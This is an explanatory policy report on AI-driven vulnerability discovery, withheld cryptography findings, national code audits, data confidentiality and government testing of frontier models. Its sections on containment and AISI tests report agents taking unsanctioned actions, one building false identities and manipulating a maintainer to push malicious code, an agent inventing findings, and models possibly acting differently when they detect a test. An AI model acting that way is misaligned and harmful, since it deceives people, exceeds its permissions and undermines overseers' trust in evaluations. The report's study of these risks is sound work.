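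A search of this kind costs little compared with replacing hospital equipment, so the two tasks compete for money less than the argument implies. Models can also help with repairs. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which uses its public models to scan code and suggest patches. An organisation can use it without privileged access, but needs engineers who can judge whether a suggested patch is correct.

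### When the finding itself is withheld

Coordinated disclosure normally ends with a public notice, but governments received an urgent warning about encryption without being told what was wrong. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

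The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so no single vendor can patch them. Every product that uses an affected method has to switch to another. A replacement already exists in post-quantum cryptography, a set of methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. The two companies say their findings do not affect NIST's published post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public.

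Neither the companies nor the US government identified the affected methods. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, wrote that they also did not say whether the findings weaken these methods or break them completely. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the flaw concerns elliptic curves, a very common basis for encryption. According to that report, which relies on unnamed sources, Anthropic found the flaw in October and OpenAI largely reproduced the finding in November. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

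Anthropic had been much more open about other results. In July, it published two attacks found by Mythos, one on a signature scheme called HAWK and one on a reduced version of the common cipher AES. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) describes both. On 30 November, Anthropic published a paper on a theoretical quantum attack against some post-quantum methods. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. Many people confused this paper with the secret findings because the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued its warning two days later.

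Accounts differ on whether the NSA also tried to stop the research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarised the New York Times' account that the agency had asked both companies to pause the research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with it. VandeHei also reported a request from the administration, and said intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. He was unsure whether every company had complied, but *Leading AI companies identify weaknesses in internet safety* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that both had continued testing. The NSA pushed back against the reports on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

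Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, wants careful disclosure but no slowdown. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people trust encryption methods because researchers have openly attacked them for decades. She adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would not stop adversaries from making them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but WannaCry is good evidence for her point about containment, since it used an exploit leaked from the NSA. Her argument does not settle which governments should hear the details before the public does. She favours coordination with "national security agencies", but most countries' agencies were not part of the consultation that Anthropic and OpenAI described.

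Britain has disclosed the most about what it was told. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse called the discovery new and valid but would not name the algorithms. He said questions about who had made it and why the details were secret were "for NSA". *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reported that the prime minister's office endorsed the NSA's assessment.

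Germany's cyber security agency, the BSI, recommended a rapid switch to quantum-safe cryptography (*BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie*, 2026). The BSI could have based this advice on the public American warning alone, so it is not evidence that Germany received the details. Clark and Roussi (2026), in *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus*, found that European officials and researchers feared having to rely on US intelligence agencies as the final judge of whether their infrastructure is secure.

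A country can start replacing its encryption without the secret, because the post-quantum standards are public. Ordinary internet users get much of the change automatically. Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, and that people whose devices update themselves will get the rest. Old controllers and software written for one ministry will not update themselves, so the gaps are the same as with patches.

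Deciding how fast to move is harder. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details, brought forward the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. The NCSC kept its existing deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. The companies may simply find it easier to change their own systems than a government does, but a country that has not seen the findings can't tell whether that explains the difference, or which of its own systems use the weakened methods. It is probably safest to start with information that must stay secret for many years, because attackers already collect encrypted data to decrypt later. *NSA drängt zum Umstieg auf Post-Quanten-Krypto* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the NSA release that stressed this danger.

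## What does an independent audit of national systems require?

A country can carry out nearly every step of an audit without a foreign AI developer. The exception is the model, which may have to come from abroad. Using a foreign service creates a serious confidentiality problem, because both the code and the flaws found in it pass through the provider's systems.

Three existing schemes offer useful experience, although all of them began before AI agents could do this work:

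- **Threat-led penetration tests** are compulsory for certain banks and other financial firms under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act. Testers imitate the attackers most likely to target the firm. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the detailed rules.
- **CBEST** is a similar scheme that British financial regulators have used since 2014. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* explains how it works.
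- **The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC)** opened in 2010 to examine the Chinese company's equipment in British telecoms networks. Huawei owned the centre, but the staff had British security clearance, and the head of the NCSC chaired the board that oversaw it.

The bank tests show whether a determined attacker could get in. HCSEC's work was closer to a code audit, and its board was unusually frank about what the centre could not verify.

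### From the inventory to the retest

The audit starts with a list of systems, ranked by how serious each one's failure would be. A simple ranking can combine how many people depend on a system with how long they could manage without it. A national payment system would then rank above a hospital's booking system, which staff can replace with paper for a day. The EU rules also require banks to consider a function's symbolic or political status. On a national list, this criterion might raise the rank of the website that publishes election results, even though its failure would not stop the count.

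Large organisations often lack a good inventory. After 13 CBEST assessments in 2025, the Bank of England named poor asset management as one of the gaps that lead to recurring vulnerabilities. A useful inventory also lists the components inside each product. HCSEC found 70 full copies of the OpenSSL encryption library, in four versions, in the software of one Huawei mobile base station. An operator that doesn't know about these copies can't tell where to install an OpenSSL patch. Making the list doesn't require an AI developer's help, but manufacturers may have to disclose what their products contain.

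Next, the auditors need **the legal right to examine the code**. A government normally has this right for software its own staff wrote and can demand it in new contracts. For products it already uses, it needs the vendor's agreement or a law. Huawei, for example, supplied its source code under an arrangement with the British government. A small country has less to offer a vendor, so it would probably get further by negotiating with other countries.

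The auditors must also check that they have received the right code. They can do this by building the program from the source and comparing the result with the vendor's shipped product, a check that HCSEC called binary equivalence. HCSEC first tried it in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's delivery team had extracted only part of the source code. In its 2019 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board still could not be confident that the code HCSEC had examined was the code running in British networks, because Huawei's build process was too disorderly. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) reported that HCSEC had since verified eight product builds. A better AI model would not have solved this problem, since it can only search the files it receives.

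An audit also requires **a model and a harness**. Auditors can build the harness themselves or adapt a published one, so the audit depends on a foreign AI developer's continuing consent only if the model is closed.

They also need **a safe copy of the system**. The bank schemes mostly test live systems instead. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* describes CBEST's simulated attacks on live banking systems. The EU rules also require live testing, but warn that it can crash systems or expose data. Live testing is riskier for a power company, which can't undo damage to a turbine the way a bank can often reverse a wrong payment. For industrial equipment, the copy should have the same controllers and software versions as the real plant, connected to a simulation of the physical process.

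Building such copies takes space and the manufacturer's cooperation. HCSEC moved to larger premises partly so that it could keep several model networks assembled at once. In 2019, Britain's four mobile operators used five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, so HCSEC had to analyse different code for each operator. Huawei was late in delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware that the centre requested in 2020.

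The copy must also keep the AI agent away from real systems. Woodward and Rogoyski treat the July break-in at Hugging Face largely as a failure of containment. Any organisation can practise containment on its own machines without owning a frontier model. They also cite Moonshot's warning that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions when its instructions are ambiguous. Auditors should therefore block the agent's network connections to everything outside the test rather than rely on telling it where to stop.

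**Specialists then confirm each finding and rank it** by its consequences in the system being audited. A severe flaw in an isolated training machine can be less urgent than a moderate one in a control room's login page. Even the Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's coding agent in 2025 needed people for this step, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, because the agent exaggerated some findings and invented others. The specialists must also be trustworthy. At HCSEC, which had 39 employees at the end of 2020, new recruits worked under escort until they received the clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers. Clearance typically took six months, so a country can't assemble such a team in the middle of a crisis.

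The last step is **repair and retest**, which usually depends on the vendor. In 2019, HCSEC found critical flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment. Huawei patched them on time but added a command that could switch off other protective checks. A retest should therefore repeat the original attack and look for new mistakes.

Repairs can also take years. Many of the circuit boards in Huawei's equipment ran an operating system that was about to lose normal support. Huawei and the operators updated or replaced 17% of these boards by the end of 2019 and another 35% in 2020.

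An audit can also work well and still give little reassurance. HCSEC reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators in 2018. The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering, not interference by the Chinese state, and offered only "limited" assurance about the equipment. It said it could offer even this largely because HCSEC's work had helped Britain understand the defects fairly well.

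### Keeping the code and the findings confidential

An AI agent sends the model every file it reads and the output of every test. If the model runs on a foreign service, that service receives the source code, details of the test network and an explanation of how to break in. The explanation is usually the most sensitive part, because someone who steals only the code still has to find the vulnerabilities in it.

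| Where the model runs | Models available | Who may hold a copy | Reach of US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| American developer's service | Closed | The developer | Direct |
| American cloud company's data centre in the region | Closed and open-weight | The cloud company | Direct, wherever the servers are |
| Locally owned cloud | Open-weight | The local company | Indirect, unless the company has substantial business in the US |
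| Government's own servers | Open-weight | The government | Very limited |

Anthropic's data terms are stricter for its strongest models than for its older ones. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and answers for all Mythos and Fable models from version 5 onward for at least 30 days on every platform, and longer if it opens a safety investigation or the law requires it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that when the rule took effect in June, it overrode agreements not to store some customers' data.

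Anthropic's employees can't normally read this data, but the company's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that a small group of approved reviewers can see a conversation if, for example, automated systems flag it, and that a tamper-proof log records each access. A security audit is quite likely to be flagged, because searching for flaws and testing exploits look much like an attack. Unless Anthropic adjusts its monitoring for vetted users, the most sensitive conversations may be the most likely to reach a human reviewer and to stay on file after 30 days.

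Business customers objected to the rule. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that it led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use, and that banks, hospitals and law firms could not adopt the models. In September, Anthropic announced a replacement, which it described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud account, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems still check for signs of misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber capabilities. The warnings go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

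This would suit a national auditor much better, but Anthropic is introducing it in phases. In the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models for internal business applications with no data retention. A security firm that audits other organisations' systems may not qualify. The offer does not mention Mythos, and Anthropic can withdraw it. In August, OpenAI announced a comparable system meant to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' prompts and answers.

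American law can give the US government access to data held by an American provider, even if nobody at the company reads it. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires US service providers to comply with valid legal orders for data they possess or control, even if the servers are in another country. A court can also forbid the provider from telling the customer. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad through American providers without an individual warrant. Congress grants this power for a few years at a time.

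These laws don't give the US government routine access to everything a provider holds, but an intelligence agency would want a foreign ministry's list of unrepaired flaws. Short retention periods reduce the risk, because a provider can't hand over data it has already deleted.

Choosing **a regional data centre** may therefore protect data less than it seems to. If a customer uses Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the retained data stays with that company rather than going to Anthropic. But both companies are American, so the CLOUD Act also applies to their servers in Frankfurt. Willing similarly distinguishes how long a provider keeps data from which country's law governs it. Customers who hold their own encryption keys can protect stored copies, but the model still has to process readable text. A European-owned cloud would reduce the legal exposure, but Anthropic offers these models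 only through its own services and three American clouds. An auditor who wants a locally owned cloud must therefore choose an open-weight model.

With domestic servers, the code and the findings never have to leave the country. The auditors must accept that open-weight models lag behind frontier models, and they must secure the servers. A central server that holds records of the flaws in every ministry and power company would attract spies. The auditors could reduce this risk by keeping each organisation's results separate and deleting working files after the repairs.

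A country can treat its public and secret code differently. Open-source components are already public, so auditors can send them to the strongest foreign model they can get, although they should still protect any new findings. The British government's audit of its own published code was a good candidate for this approach. Auditors could use a domestic server for secret code, network maps and the configuration of industrial controllers. Splitting the work would lose some context, and auditors might miss flaws in how the public and private parts interact.

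### Four tests of independence

An audit's independence depends on who sets its scope, who holds the results, who can check them and who can stop the work. An audit that uses a foreign tool can therefore still be independent, and conducting one domestically doesn't guarantee independence.

**Scope** matters because an organisation that chooses what is tested can leave out its worst systems. Under the EU rules, the bank selects the functions and a public authority validates the important decisions. HCSEC set priorities together with the operators and the NCSC, and the NCSC signed off the programme. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) says that the NCSC must be able to choose products "in its sole discretion", but that a contractual matter had limited this freedom in 2020.

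An AI developer doesn't choose which systems a foreign auditor examines, but its filters can narrow the scope in practice by blocking some tests.

Whoever **holds the results** can repair the flaws, hide them or exploit them. CBEST participants must normally give the regulator their results unredacted, so a bank can't leave out embarrassing findings. HCSEC sent its reports to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was nationally significant, HCSEC could delay giving Huawei the details so that Britain could protect itself first, as happened in 2019. That year, however, three reports on low-impact issues reached Huawei before the NCSC or the operators formally received them.

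Auditors of national systems could follow the same order, telling the system's owner and the national agency, and the vendor at the same time or soon after. If the auditors use Anthropic's service under its standard terms, the company also keeps a copy for at least a month.

**Checking the results** requires someone with no stake in the original findings. The EU rules let a bank use its own testers but require it to hire outside testers for at least every third test. CBEST requires testing by independent, accredited firms. Ernst & Young checked HCSEC's independence from Huawei's headquarters each year but did not assess the quality of its technical work.

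In an AI audit, a second team should be able to reproduce each finding from the code, the recorded steps and the same version of the model. This is easier with an open-weight model, because the auditors can keep the exact version indefinitely, while a developer can retire a closed one.

A second team can also help estimate how many flaws both teams missed. Suppose the first team finds 40 real flaws, and a second team using a different model finds 30, including 20 that the first team found. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it seems to find about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of about 60. Together, the teams have found 50 different flaws, which leaves about 10.

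This method assumes that the searches are independent and that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, models tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, so the true number of flaws is probably higher than the estimate. Even so, the estimate is more informative than a single model's report that it found no flaws.

Someone with no formal role in an audit may have the power to stop it. HCSEC's managing director needed a letter of authority from Huawei to control the centre's budget and staff. The letter expired in December 2020 and its replacement was late, although the centre carried on working.

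The more serious interference came from the US government. In May 2019, it placed Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology. It later added Huawei's British subsidiary, which included HCSEC. This impeded or delayed some of the centre's purchases of security testing tools. In November 2020, Huawei and the NCSC moved HCSEC to a new company that was not on the list because they saw no other way to keep it running.

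An American export measure disrupted a British audit of Chinese equipment years before the order that suspended Mythos. The measure affected ordinary tools too, which suggests that a country should check all its audit software for foreign dependencies. An open-weight model on domestic servers protects the audit from an AI developer's decision, but not from a missing licence for another essential tool.

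The bank schemes are limited in a different way, because they test only occasionally. The EU rules allow at least 12 weeks for the active attack, after roughly four weeks of gathering intelligence. A commentator quoted by Professional Security called CBEST assessments limited and "point in time", although testers succeeded with 469 tactics across 13 of them. AI agents can complement these tests by repeating a code search whenever the code or the model changes.

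### What would it cost to search 10 million lines of code?

Suppose a tax agency wants to search 10 million lines of its own code. At about ten tokens a line, the model has to read 100 million tokens. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview at launch, so one reading would have cost $2,500. But that pays only for reading each line once, without writing down any findings. The fuller estimate below rests on illustrative assumptions:

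- An agent returns to the code repeatedly and follows connections between files. Each pass therefore uses 20 times the length of the code, or 2 billion input tokens, and produces 100 million output tokens.
- The auditors make three passes with a closed model and ten with an open-weight model, because the weaker model misses more each time.
- An open-weight model on rented machines costs $1 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens.
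- After automated checks, the closed model leaves 1,000 alerts, and specialists need four hours on average to confirm, rank and write up each one. The open-weight model leaves another 500, all false, which take an hour each to dismiss.
- An hour of a specialist's time costs $100.

| | Mythos Preview at launch price | Mythos 5.2 | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens, input / output | $25 / $125 | $8 / $40 | $1 / $4 |
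| One simple reading | $2,500 | $800 | $100 |
| One full pass | $62,500 | $20,000 | $2,400 |
| All passes | $187,500 | $60,000 | $24,000 |
| Staff time | $400,000 | $400,000 | $450,000 |
| Total | $587,500 | $460,000 | $474,000 |

Staff time is the largest cost in every column, at about two thirds of the total with Mythos Preview and 95% with the open-weight model. The 1,000 alerts alone take nearly two and a half years of full-time work, or about six months for a team of five. The open-weight model saves $36,000 in usage fees compared with Mythos 5.2, which pays for 360 hours of specialists' time. It is therefore cheaper overall only if it produces fewer than 360 extra false alarms. Better automated checks would save the agency more than a lower price per token.

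The least certain assumption is how often the agent rereads the code. Fort scanned the somewhat smaller FreeBSD kernel for less than $100, while Vidoc's more careful method cost up to $30 per file. If the tax agency's files average 300 lines, searching them all at $30 each would cost $1 million. The estimate for the closed models may also be too high, because developers charge less for text a model has already processed. Anthropic cut that price by 75% with Fable 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

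The totals leave out repairs and the test copy, which could easily cost more than the search. They also leave out the value of confidentiality. If the rented machines belong to a domestic company, the agency pays about 3% more than it would with Mythos 5.2 and keeps its code and findings in the country. However, even ten passes with the open-weight model may miss flaws that the stronger model would have found.

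## Can a government test a foreign model for itself?

A government can test an open-weight model without asking anyone, because it can download the model. With a closed model, it can test only the public version unless the developer cooperates. The American developers have agreed to cooperate with Britain. The European Union has had the legal power to demand access since August 2026, but its cyber agency got access to Mythos 5 through negotiation.

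### Why governments want their own results

A developer's claims about its own model are hard to accept without independent evidence. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, partly because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks. A ministry deciding whether to pay for urgent repairs needs an assessment from someone who doesn't sell AI models.

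Tests also give early warning of the capabilities attackers may soon have. Open-weight models trail closed ones by months, so today's results for a closed model are a rough forecast of what freely downloadable models will be able to do next year. When AISI published its results for OpenAI's Astra models on 1 December, Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), warning that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

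The third reason to test is to choose a model for audits. In AISI's July comparison, one long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A government could weigh these prices against how far each model got. It should also try the models on its own code, since a range measures skill at attacking networks and an auditor mostly needs to find flaws in software.

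### What an evaluator needs

Developers keep changing a model after they first show it to testers, so the version a government tests may not be the one in use. According to The Decoder, the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version, which Anthropic also gave to its partners, completed it in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. But the later version also completed a second simulation that the first could not, so the improvement was probably real.

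A model that refuses a task scores zero, just like a model that can't do it. To measure what a model can do, an evaluator therefore needs a version with its safeguards switched off. Testing the safeguards is a separate job that requires them to be switched on.

A model may score well on a public test because it has memorized the answers. Secret tests reduce this risk, but they take a lot of work to maintain. AISI took five months to design, build and secure its hardest range, Zero Energy, and two models solved it the first time AISI used it.

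The slower of those two models, GPT-6 Astra, took a median of 42.6 hours per successful run. An evaluator with only one day of access would have had to stop most of these runs before they succeeded, and might have reported that the model failed. Usage fees are modest. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000 at the median price.

**Freedom to publish.** The evaluator should be able to publish the scores and the limits of the test without the developer's approval. A developer that can veto a report can hide an embarrassing result, and readers who know about the veto will trust favourable results less. Some details, such as an unpatched flaw the model found during the test, should stay private for a while.

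**Containing the model** during tests is just as important. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran 122 tests with internet access and without the developers' cyber filters. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of these tests, 17 by agents running on Mythos 5 and two by agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers, created false identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve the code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm. A government that runs such tests carelessly could damage systems in other countries and perhaps lose the developer's cooperation.

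### What an ordinary account can show

A government with no special access can still buy an account and test what the public gets. This is often the most practical test for an audit team, because it shows how much legitimate work the model's filters block. It also shows how easily an attacker might get round them.

A bad score on a dangerous task proves little, because the tester can't tell whether a filter or the model's limits caused it. A good score is more informative, since it shows the model can do at least that much. Public access also comes too late for anyone who wants to prepare before a release.

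| Access | What a tester can learn | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | How the filters behave, and how well the public model searches the government's own code | Ability without the filters |
| Version without safeguards, on the developer's servers | Ability to exploit flaws and attack a cyber range | Whether the model behaves differently because it recognises a test |
| The model's internals | Signs inside the model that it recognises a test, and its ability after further training | How well the developer monitors real customers |

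Testing a model on a cyber range requires only the second kind of access. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let the evaluator's harness send requests to a version of the model without safeguards.

A model's internals are its weights and the intermediate numbers it computes while running. A tester who has them can look for patterns that appear when the model treats a situation as artificial, or train the model further to see whether it has abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out. Researchers are still developing these methods, so access to the internals would not settle every doubt. AISI says some of its Model Transparency team's work requires weights, which is one reason it values open-weight models.

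The July incident led to a dispute of this kind. Both AISI and Anthropic found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, and newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they detected that they were being tested. Better training would give defenders more reason to trust the newer models, but if the models detected the test, the good results may not carry over to a real network. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone.

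### How AISI tests a model's ability to attack

AISI tests models with short tasks and cyber ranges. Each short task, called a capture-the-flag challenge, tests one skill by requiring the model to exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The full set has 96 tasks at four levels of difficulty, and the hardest typically require more than ten years' experience.

A range tests whether a model can combine the skills. The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on which AISI also tested open-weight models, runs across about 20 machines in four connected parts of a company network. The testers give the model a starting point inside the network and let it work alone. It has to explore, find a weak machine, take control of it and use what it finds there to reach the next one. AISI records how many steps the model completes as it uses more tokens, up to 100 million per run, so a model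 that fails near the end still scores higher than one that fails at the start.

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. Mythos Preview also succeeded in 73% of its attempts at short expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Its scores were still rising when it reached the token limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced better results.

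That range was an easy target, with planted weaknesses, no defensive tools and nobody watching for intruders. Setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

The April tests showed even less about industrial systems. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, includes the kind of equipment that controls physical processes. Mythos Preview at first failed to complete it, but only because it got stuck in the office part of the network and never reached the industrial part, so a power company could not conclude from the failure that its controllers were safe.

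### The harder range of December 2026

AISI designed Zero Energy to remove some of these weaknesses. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed its design. It contains no planted route for an attacker, so a model has to find one that the builders didn't know about.

The network described in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) has three separate systems of user accounts, for the corporate, management and research departments. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators' work and software that looks for attacks on each machine. The model began on a computer with standard attack tools but no login details for the network. Its goal was to recover the stored, scrambled form of the chief administrator's password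 in the research department, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. The testers gave it no further guidance.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A fault unrelated to the model cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Even with a perfect record in twelve runs, the true success rate could be as low as about 74%, but such a record rules out luck as the explanation for the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

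A misconfigured router in the test range let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that face the internet. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI treats the result as an attack by someone who already has a foothold. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from a foothold inside it, but much weaker evidence that they can break in from the internet. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

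Nobody was defending the network either. The security software ran automatically, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or shut the intruder out. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, so an alert security team would have had time to react. A separate evaluation by Irregular gives some idea of how a model might fare against such a team. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that involved evading detection, its average success rate was 52%, almost the same as Sol's 51%.

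The range was also easier to attack than a well-run network in other ways. The testers had turned off a Windows feature that isolates login secrets, because it worked badly on their simulated machines, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. But the network had no old, forgotten equipment or real users to trick, which help attackers in most organisations. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools or a human guiding the model could improve on them.

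The outside evaluator's results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating of its own model. That rating also covers models that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

### Britain's access rests on agreement

AISI describes itself as a research organisation within Britain's technology department, and no British law obliges a developer to give it a model. Whittaker writes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in October 2025 on voluntary work with AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, to test and strengthen safeguards. The developers had provided what AISI called deep access to their systems, well beyond ordinary accounts.

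The American export order showed the limits of such an agreement in June 2026. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the order also shut out cyber defenders from partner countries. Anthropic's willingness to work with AISI therefore made no difference. AISI was testing Mythos 5 by late July, after the order had ended.

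On 8 July, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. He defended the voluntary system but said that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach. Within three months, AISI had missed one model and faced a White House request to hold back others. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that Narayan expected early access to continue. The next big test supports his expectation, at least for OpenAI. AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI's own safety report on the model, which Thesis9 dates to 17 November.

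The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* collects differing reactions to the missed tests. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth" and that testing should be mandatory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought it "unserious" for Britain to base a strategy on AISI for more than two years, because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, called the episode a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. That capacity is probably Britain's best leverage with developers, who get useful tests from it.

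CAISI has no legal right to test models either. Companies can leave its voluntary agreements at any time, and no statute lets it delay a release, The Next Web reported. But the US government, unlike Britain's, can impose export controls on an American developer.

### The EU's legal right

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations.

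The European Commission supervises developers of general-purpose AI models through its AI Office and can demand documents and information from them. If these are not enough to judge whether a developer complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it request access through the developer's online interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording seems broad enough to cover a version of the model without safeguards, although a developer might dispute this.

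The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them a year later. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation raises serious concerns about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, and it can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

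ENISA's access to Mythos 5 does not appear to have come from these powers. The agency got the model less than six weeks after the powers became enforceable, but Anthropic had already agreed in June to provide it, and the Commission credited the company's cooperation. The powers also belong to the Commission, not to ENISA. They may still have helped indirectly, since a company that expects a legal demand has a reason to agree early.

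The Commission's September announcement included no findings from ENISA's tests, which had just started. A confidential report could help the Commission decide whether to use its powers, but a hospital in Portugal couldn't use it for planning. The Act's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets, so even a compelled evaluation might produce a less detailed public report than AISI's account of Zero Energy.

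### Which is worth more, a right or an agreement?

A voluntary agreement can give a government earlier access to a model. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch, while the AI Act largely does not cover research and testing before a model reaches the European market. An agreement can also be quicker to use, because nobody has to establish a legal ground or wait for an appeal. But the developer or its government can stop cooperating.

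A legal right is harder to withdraw, but a developer can avoid it by not offering the model in Europe. The cost of doing that depends on the model. Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €40 billion, a fifth of it from the EU. The largest fine for refusing access would be €1.2 billion, while leaving the European market would cost €8 billion a year in sales. A sensible company wouldn't give up its main product there to escape a test, but holding back a restricted model with a few dozen European users would cost it almost nothing.

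So the right is strongest for mass-market models and weakest for models released only to selected defenders. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations at launch, which probably put it beyond the Commission's reach. The Commission would have a better case with Mythos 5.2, because Anthropic sells the same underlying model to the European public as Fable 5.2. It could argue that the model is already on the market and that the safeguards are only one layer of the product. No court has ruled on this.

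Political pressure is another weak point. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) discusses policy researcher Anton Leicht's view that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile and that the United States won't let foreign rules bind its developers. An export order could also forbid a company to give the Commission what European law requires. The company would then have to break one of the two laws or leave the European market.

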